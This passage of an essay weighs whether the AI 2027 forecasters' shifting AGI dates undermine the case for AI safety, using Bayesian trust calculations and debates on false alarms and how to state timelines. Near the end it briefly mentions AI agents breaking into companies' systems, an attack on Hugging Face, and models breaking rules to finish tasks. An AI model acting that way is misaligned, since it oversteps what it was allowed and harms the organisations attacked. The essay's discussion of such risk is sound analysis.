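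Still, openness doesn't show that the forecasts were good. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to push her date back next month, she should do it now. Kokotajlo pushed his median back four times between February 2025 and January 2026, which may mean that he was reacting too slowly to signs that his dates were too early. Four changes are too few to be sure, and some drift is normal because every month without AGI rules out the earliest dates.

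The next two revisions, in April and August 2026, moved the dates earlier. That makes it harder to see the project as a steady retreat, and less likely that the forecasters were only trying to avoid a failed deadline, since an earlier date can be proved wrong sooner.

The shortening of the forecast in April appears to have produced nothing like January's headlines. Newspapers may prefer stories about someone backing down, but the coverage could have been lopsided without any hostility to the forecasters. A reporter who mistakenly believed the original forecast was 2027 would have overestimated how much it lengthened in January. The same reporter would have seen Kokotajlo's new date of mid-2029 as just a smaller delay, which is less newsworthy.

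The AI Futures Project still had standing with the press after the January coverage. When it released its next major essay, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, Axios got the first look and said the group's earlier work had reached Vance and "created waves among AI researchers and the media". The new essay calls for governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040. While the team was still writing it, Lifland told AXRP that AGI would arrive by default in roughly 2030 in the scenario. The year in the title is therefore a recommendation, but someone who knows only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily conclude that the group has pushed its forecast back by thirteen years.

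## Does a late forecast discredit the case for AI safety?

Someone who hears that the *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates might draw any of these conclusions:

- The date was wrong.
- The forecaster is unreliable.
- The danger is not serious.

Critics often inferred from a missed date that the warnings about AI's dangers were wrong, but the date and the danger are separate claims that need separate evidence. A forecaster who misses a date can still be more reliable than his critics, and even an unreliable forecaster can be right that a technology is dangerous.

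### Was the date wrong?

A critic can show that a forecast's date was wrong only if the prediction was clear and its deadline has passed. The closest example is Dario Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, which was wrong unless he meant only Anthropic's own code.

As of December 2026, the deadline in *AI 2027* has not passed. Kokotajlo's later forecast dates are a good reason to expect that the scenario's timeline is too early, but nobody can call it a failure yet.

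Probabilistic forecasts are harder to grade. A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 thinks it probably won't, so he should not be surprised if it doesn't. To decide whether he deserves less trust, one has to compare his forecast with one that gave a different probability.

### Is the forecaster unreliable?

Suppose an official gives a 50% chance that a forecaster understands AI progress correctly and a 50% chance that a sceptic does. The forecaster says AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the sceptic says 2%. Then 2027 ends without AGI.

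That outcome had an 80% chance if the forecaster was right and a 98% chance if the sceptic was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence, gives her new level of trust in the forecaster:

0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.45

Her trust falls from 50% to about 45%. If the forecaster had said 90%, the 0.80 in the formula would be 0.10, and her trust would fall to about 9%.

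| Chance the forecaster gave | Trust in him if AGI doesn't arrive | Trust in him if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 83% |
| 20% | 45% | 91% |
| 50% | 34% | 96% |
| 90% | 9% | 98% |

A missed date is therefore strong evidence against a forecaster only if he was confident in it. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, so he gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't arrive, the official's trust in him should still be at least 34%. A sceptic who said 2% risks more, because he would lose nearly all his credibility if AGI did arrive.

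But how much trust people lose after a missed forecast depends on how confident they thought the forecaster was. Someone who took the title *AI 2027* to mean "almost certainly in 2027" will judge a miss as if the forecaster had been 90% sure, even if a footnote gave a much lower probability. The press made this misunderstanding worse, but the forecasters contributed to it by choosing that title.

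Trust in a forecaster should also fall with each miss. Suppose the forecaster says every January that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving that year, and the sceptic says 2% every time. The official's trust in the forecaster should be down to 27% after five years without AGI, and to 12% after ten.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* applies this kind of reasoning to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The post gives evidence that he made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career, without obviously learning from the earlier ones. But he also developed many of the first arguments about AI risk and has probably thought about the subject longer than anyone. The post concludes that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field. This is a sensible way to treat a poor record, because it gives less weight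 to one man's estimates without discrediting the whole subject. Other people also believe in the danger, for their own reasons.

The calculation assumes that either the forecaster or the sceptic is right, when both could be wrong, and it leaves out how they reached their numbers. titotal found that the *AI 2027* model's results barely depended on its starting point, which is a better reason to distrust its dates than a miss in 2027 would be. Newport, a sceptic, suggested that AI might not get much better for a while. That proved wrong within about six months, so he should lose some trust too.

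### Whose predictions were they?

Critics can hold a missed forecast only against the people who believed it. In this dispute, they often grouped company executives with AI safety advocates, and some of the advocates did the same.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) criticised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for expecting AGI too late. A reader replied that people could be wrong in both directions. The reader cited predictions that might prove too early, including Anthropic's forecast for early 2027, Aschenbrenner's essay and *AI 2027*, all from what the reader called prominent voices in the AI safety community.

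That description partly fits Anthropic. Amodei and Clark run a company that sells AI, and they also warn that AI could be catastrophic. When one of them gives a date, he speaks as both an executive and an advocate, so it is reasonable for him to lose credibility in both roles if he is wrong.

It is much less reasonable to blame everyone who worries about AI for Amodei's mistake. Mowshowitz said in March 2025 that he would bet against Amodei's prediction about code. When it failed, he concluded that Amodei had mainly misjudged how fast people adopt new tools, and he advised putting less weight on Anthropic's other projections. Altman's promises about GPT-5 have even less to do with safety advocates, because he made them to promote a product.

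In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that warnings of imminent AGI made the AI companies far more powerful than they deserved to be and drowned out calmer predictions. This is plausible, because anyone who believes a company is about to build the most powerful technology in history will think the company is very valuable. But executives were telling investors the same thing with far more money behind them, so it is hard to know how much the warnings added.

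Marcus's accusation also doesn't rule out a real danger. He says he is "fully with the doomers in wanting to prepare for the future", and according to the note about him at the end of the essay, even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot".

### Is the danger less serious if AGI comes later?

In December 2025, *MIT Technology Review* published *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* in a package of stories about correcting AI hype. For the article, Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, interviewed 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the previous year. None of the main figures he quotes thought this made the danger less serious, and they generally still wanted stronger regulation.

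Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that experts used to expect AGI in many decades, and now mostly expect it in anywhere from a few years to 20. A delay of a year or two is small compared with that change. She thought that "we should have a lot of people working on this" even if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years.

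These interviews show what the interviewees think their case depends on. They can't show that the danger is real, because Lovely chose people known for their concern about AI, and someone who has spent years warning about a danger has reasons to keep believing in it. But there is independent evidence for Russell's claim. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work when its best-known forecast put transformative AI around 2050, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts were once decades away.

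Pushing the forecast for AGI a few years later barely changes the risk that it causes a catastrophe this century. That risk is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. The risk is 8%. If new evidence moves the most likely date from 2028 to 2033 but changes nothing else, the risk is still 8%. If the evidence also lowers the chance of AGI this century to 75%, the risk is 7.5%.

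Delay can reduce the risk much more if people use the time well. If five extra years allow researchers and governments to halve the chance of a catastrophe, the risk falls from 8% to 4%. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, told Lovely, "Thank God we have more time," while Kokotajlo complained that AI policy seemed to be getting worse and called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Their relief and frustration are consistent, although Lovely calls the mixture a near contradiction. The extra time is only worth having if somebody prepares during it, and Kokotajlo thought officials were using the delay as a reason not to.

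To show that the danger is not serious, critics need evidence about what AGI would do, or about how easily people could control it. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, named two developments that would be reassuring:

- AI progress starts to need even more computing power than the current trend implies. The first superintelligences would then depend on huge data centres and could run few copies of themselves, which would give people more time to adapt.
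- Progress in algorithms slows down even though companies use increasingly capable AI to write code. That would suggest that self-improvement will be slow.

Neither is simply a late date. METR's finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic points away from the second.

### How much does the date change what people should do?

Ryan Greenblatt argues that moderate differences in timelines, such as whether someone's median is 6 or 15 years away, should change plans very little. He thinks AGI within ten years is likely enough to justify strong action, and that nobody can confidently rule out enormous changes within three. He says strategy would change if a very early date became much more likely, for example if the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%.

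This is mostly convincing, but the two numbers usually change together. The table shows the chance of AGI arriving within three years and within ten for different medians, if the chance is the same every year.

| Median | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 29% | 69% |
| 15 years | 13% | 37% |
| 100 years | 2% | 7% |

Someone whose median forecast for AGI is 15 years away still has plenty of reason to prepare, since a 37% chance of AGI within a decade is high for something so consequential. But moving the median from 6 years to 15 more than halves the chance of AGI within three years. By Greenblatt's standard, that can matter to people deciding whether to drop everything for an emergency. A median of a century would change almost everyone's plans.

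The date of AGI also matters much more for some projects than for others. One researcher reported that funders had repeatedly declined to support genetic work on human intelligence because they expected AGI to come too soon for it to matter. Such work takes decades to produce results, so its value depends heavily on whether AGI within 20 years is 90% or 40% likely.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, recommends that people deciding how to allocate money or effort multiply the probability of each scenario by how much good the work would do in it. If AGI has a 25% chance of coming soon and a 75% chance of coming later, a project that helps only in the early scenario must do three times as much good there to be as worthwhile as one that helps only in the later scenario. It might, if few people are preparing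 for an early date or if an early AGI would be more dangerous, but someone has to make that argument for each project.

Critics are right that a later arrival of AGI weakens some of the advocates' proposals. In March 2023, many advocates called for a six-month pause. Six months would be an eighth of the time left to prepare if AGI were four years away, but only a fortieth if it were twenty years away. The pause would have about the same drawbacks either way, so the case for it depends heavily on an early date.

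A late forecast does less to weaken the case for other measures. A disclosure law like SB 53 imposes a relatively small burden, and a government will need time to learn how to use what companies report. Research on controlling advanced AI could take decades, so it is more likely to succeed if advanced AI arrives later.

The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, argues that a strong proposal shouldn't depend on every small update to the forecasts. That is true of small updates, but an indefinite pause is much harder to defend if AGI is thirty years away, because the world would give up the benefits of better AI long before the danger arrived.

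Advocates have also proposed rules that now look far too strict. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, recommended heavy obligations for developers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to promise to stop work on, or even withdraw, any model they couldn't prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, which is a thousandth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Advocates can propose a rule to guard against a disaster without predicting that the disaster will happen. But a government that adopted this rule would have placed a heavy burden on developers for very little safety, and critics can fairly remember that when they hear the next proposal.

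### False alarms

The journalist Kevin Roose said in late 2024 that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing AI systems that did not end the world. Around the same time, one advocate asked on Twitter for examples of specific AI catastrophe predictions that had already proved false, and received none that qualified. The search was far from thorough, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably shared the advocate's views. Still, people who accuse advocates of crying wolf often mistake a warning about future systems for a claim that current ones are about to kill people.

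Mowshowitz has defended warnings that haven't come true yet with two analogies. He imagines a man in 1911 who mocks a 1906 warning of war, and someone in February 2020 who dismisses a Covid warning from the previous November because nobody he knows has caught it. Nobody could have given that warning in November 2019, since the first reports of the disease came at the end of December. But the comparison is still useful, because by February doctors could measure how fast the virus was spreading. Few people outside China knew a patient then, as one would expect early in a growing epidemic.

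The 1911 analogy concerns a danger with no such curve to follow. Suppose someone in 1906 gave equal credence to a pessimist, who put the chance of a great war starting at 5% each year, and an optimist, who put it at 1%. After five years of peace, their confidence in the pessimist should have fallen from 50% to about 45%. Those years of peace were some evidence against the warning, but not nearly enough to dismiss it.

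AI resembles Covid in having measured trends, such as METR's time horizons. It differs from both cases in that nobody has seen AGI, whereas people in 1911 had seen great wars and people in 2020 knew about earlier pandemics. Other warnings have also failed. *Consider chilling out in 2028* describes two predictions its writer remembers from his parents' stories, that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before the 21st century. The analogies give no reason to think the warning about AI is correct.

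People with good judgement can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1%. A warning of a 2% chance therefore justifies the precaution, even though about 98 out of 100 such warnings will be false alarms.

That argument leaves out how false alarms make people less likely to listen to later ones. If each false alarm causes a tenth of the remaining audience to stop listening, about 35% will still be listening after ten. The LessWrong writer has a similar worry. He argues that frightening people makes sense if they are in a burning house, but not if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, because fear will leave them exhausted and just as trapped. He believes that long-term fear has already led people in the AI safety community to burn out and to excuse dishonest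 tactics.

He also doubts that most people can make use of a 10% chance of disaster. In his experience, they treat it as either nothing or a certainty. So he expects that if the events of *AI 2027* don't happen on time, the public will either have forgotten the scenario or use its failure to dismiss other warnings, including ones that experts consider more likely.

There is little systematic evidence about how quickly audiences tire of warnings. The events of 2026 suggest that a single disappointing year does less damage than he feared, since Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction still reached a huge audience thirteen months after GPT-5's launch. But by then people had seen AI agents break into other companies' systems, and they might have tired of warnings much faster without those incidents.

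### Can the warning fail?

A friend of the LessWrong writer compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. The writer suspects that in 2028 people will say timelines are a little longer than they thought, but AGI is still very close. In mid-2025 he therefore proposed a "stop loss", the point at which investors decide in advance to sell a falling share so that they can't keep talking themselves into holding it. If the world in January 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, he wants the community to stop and reconsider its focus on doom.

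He wrote the post partly because he thinks some of the fear may come from old emotional pain that has nothing to do with AI. He admits that this is speculation and would be hard to disprove. This explanation is a much weaker argument than his request for a test in advance, because even if he is right about people's feelings, AI could still be dangerous.

Several commenters objected to judging the forecasts in 2028. One thought that most people with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so about 80% of their forecasts would make no distinctive prediction about 2028. But the same commenter agreed that public attention had gone mainly to the earliest dates, and expected many people to think the whole community had confidently predicted AGI by 2028, which would cause conflict later.

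The writer replied that waiting a decade for a test could mean another decade of needless fear. The other commenters offered several tests:

- One suggested 2032 or 2034 as a better year, because companies will probably be unable to keep increasing computing power at the current rate beyond about 2030. If that happens and transformative AI has still not arrived, progress should slow.
- Another pointed to signs that would be visible sooner. If nobody is willing to build the next generation of giant data centres in 2027 or 2028, or if AI companies' revenues stop growing, forecasters should expect AGI later.
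- A third had first estimated superintelligence for 2035 to 2045 in the mid-2000s, moved away from that forecast by 2018 because AI wasn't advancing fast enough, and returned to it after GPT-3.5. This commenter promised to move away again if AI was still stalled in 2035.

Forecasts of AGI can fail, and repeated delays should steadily reduce trust in people who keep giving high odds of an early date. In 2023, Hinton forecast that AI would surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't clearly fail before 2043. That is a long wait, but the 20-year limit was part of his original forecast and wasn't added after a missed deadline.

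The claim that superintelligence would be dangerous is harder to test. The commenter who listed the reassuring developments compared the obvious test, building one and seeing what happens, to "pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". Advocates can't reasonably ask people to accept the claim just because the full test is too dangerous. But they can make predictions about less powerful systems, such as whether models will break rules to complete a task more or less often as they become more capable. The attack on Hugging Face was some evidence for the advocates' claim. If better models became reliably easier to control over several years, that should count against it.

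### How to give a date without losing trust

Safety advocates disagree about how to avoid the damage from missed dates. Yudkowsky would rather they stopped giving dates. In the discussion of his December 2025 post, he said he had long told people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". Giving no date avoids the risk of missing it, but also makes it hard to earn much trust by being right. A reader told Yudkowsky that he had implied dates himself, through a bet about 2030 and a tweet suggesting that young children might not live to see kindergarten. People will infer a date from remarks like these, and the forecaster has less control over what they infer than if he had published his own numbers.

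The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, prefers to give the whole spread of dates. He turns Kokotajlo's forecast for transformative AI into American presidential terms:

| When transformative AI arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current presidential term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

This is much more useful to a government than a single year. It shows that the current president might have to deal with transformative AI, but a later one probably will. It also makes it hard to say the forecast failed if nothing happens by January 2029. Ord applies the same reasoning to slow projects. He thinks a book he might write has a one in five chance of coming too late, which leaves four fifths of its expected value.

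A reader asked Ord how to explain this to friends who aren't used to probabilities and find "between 2030 and 2040" uselessly vague. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the three dates by which the forecaster thinks it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of happening, much as American universities publish the range of their students' test scores. The first reader thought this would confuse more than 90% of people. Ord's sentence probably suits a conversation better, and the three dates a newspaper or government report.

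People agreed less about which year to put in a story. The same reader thought the *AI 2027* team should have picked a date from 2028 to 2030, because if 2027 passes quietly, many people will conclude that "tech-bro idiots" are always wrong and miss the point of the scenario. Someone else replied that it can be more responsible to warn people about a serious danger that might come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. A warning about an unlikely early date can be worth giving, but the date's probability should be stated prominently. One of the *AI 2027* authors said a scenario could use the most likely year as long as the team was open about its reasons.

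Other advocates worry that too much caution would make the warnings useless. The advocate who had asked for failed predictions recommended that people emphasise uncertainty and present new rules as protection against a possible catastrophe. A reader objected that politicians rarely act urgently on hedged language. This reader thought AGI had about a 90% chance of leading to disaster by default, and was willing to look foolish if it didn't.

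Someone who believes the disaster is 90% likely should say so, but if it doesn't happen, the official in the earlier example would be right to trust that person much less. The greater risk is that she would also lose trust in the advocates who had said 20%. They can partly protect themselves by publishing their own numbers and openly disagreeing with the more confident forecasts, as Mowshowitz did with Amodei's. The advocate who recommended caution also wrote that if AI capable of taking power from humanity hasn't appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf.
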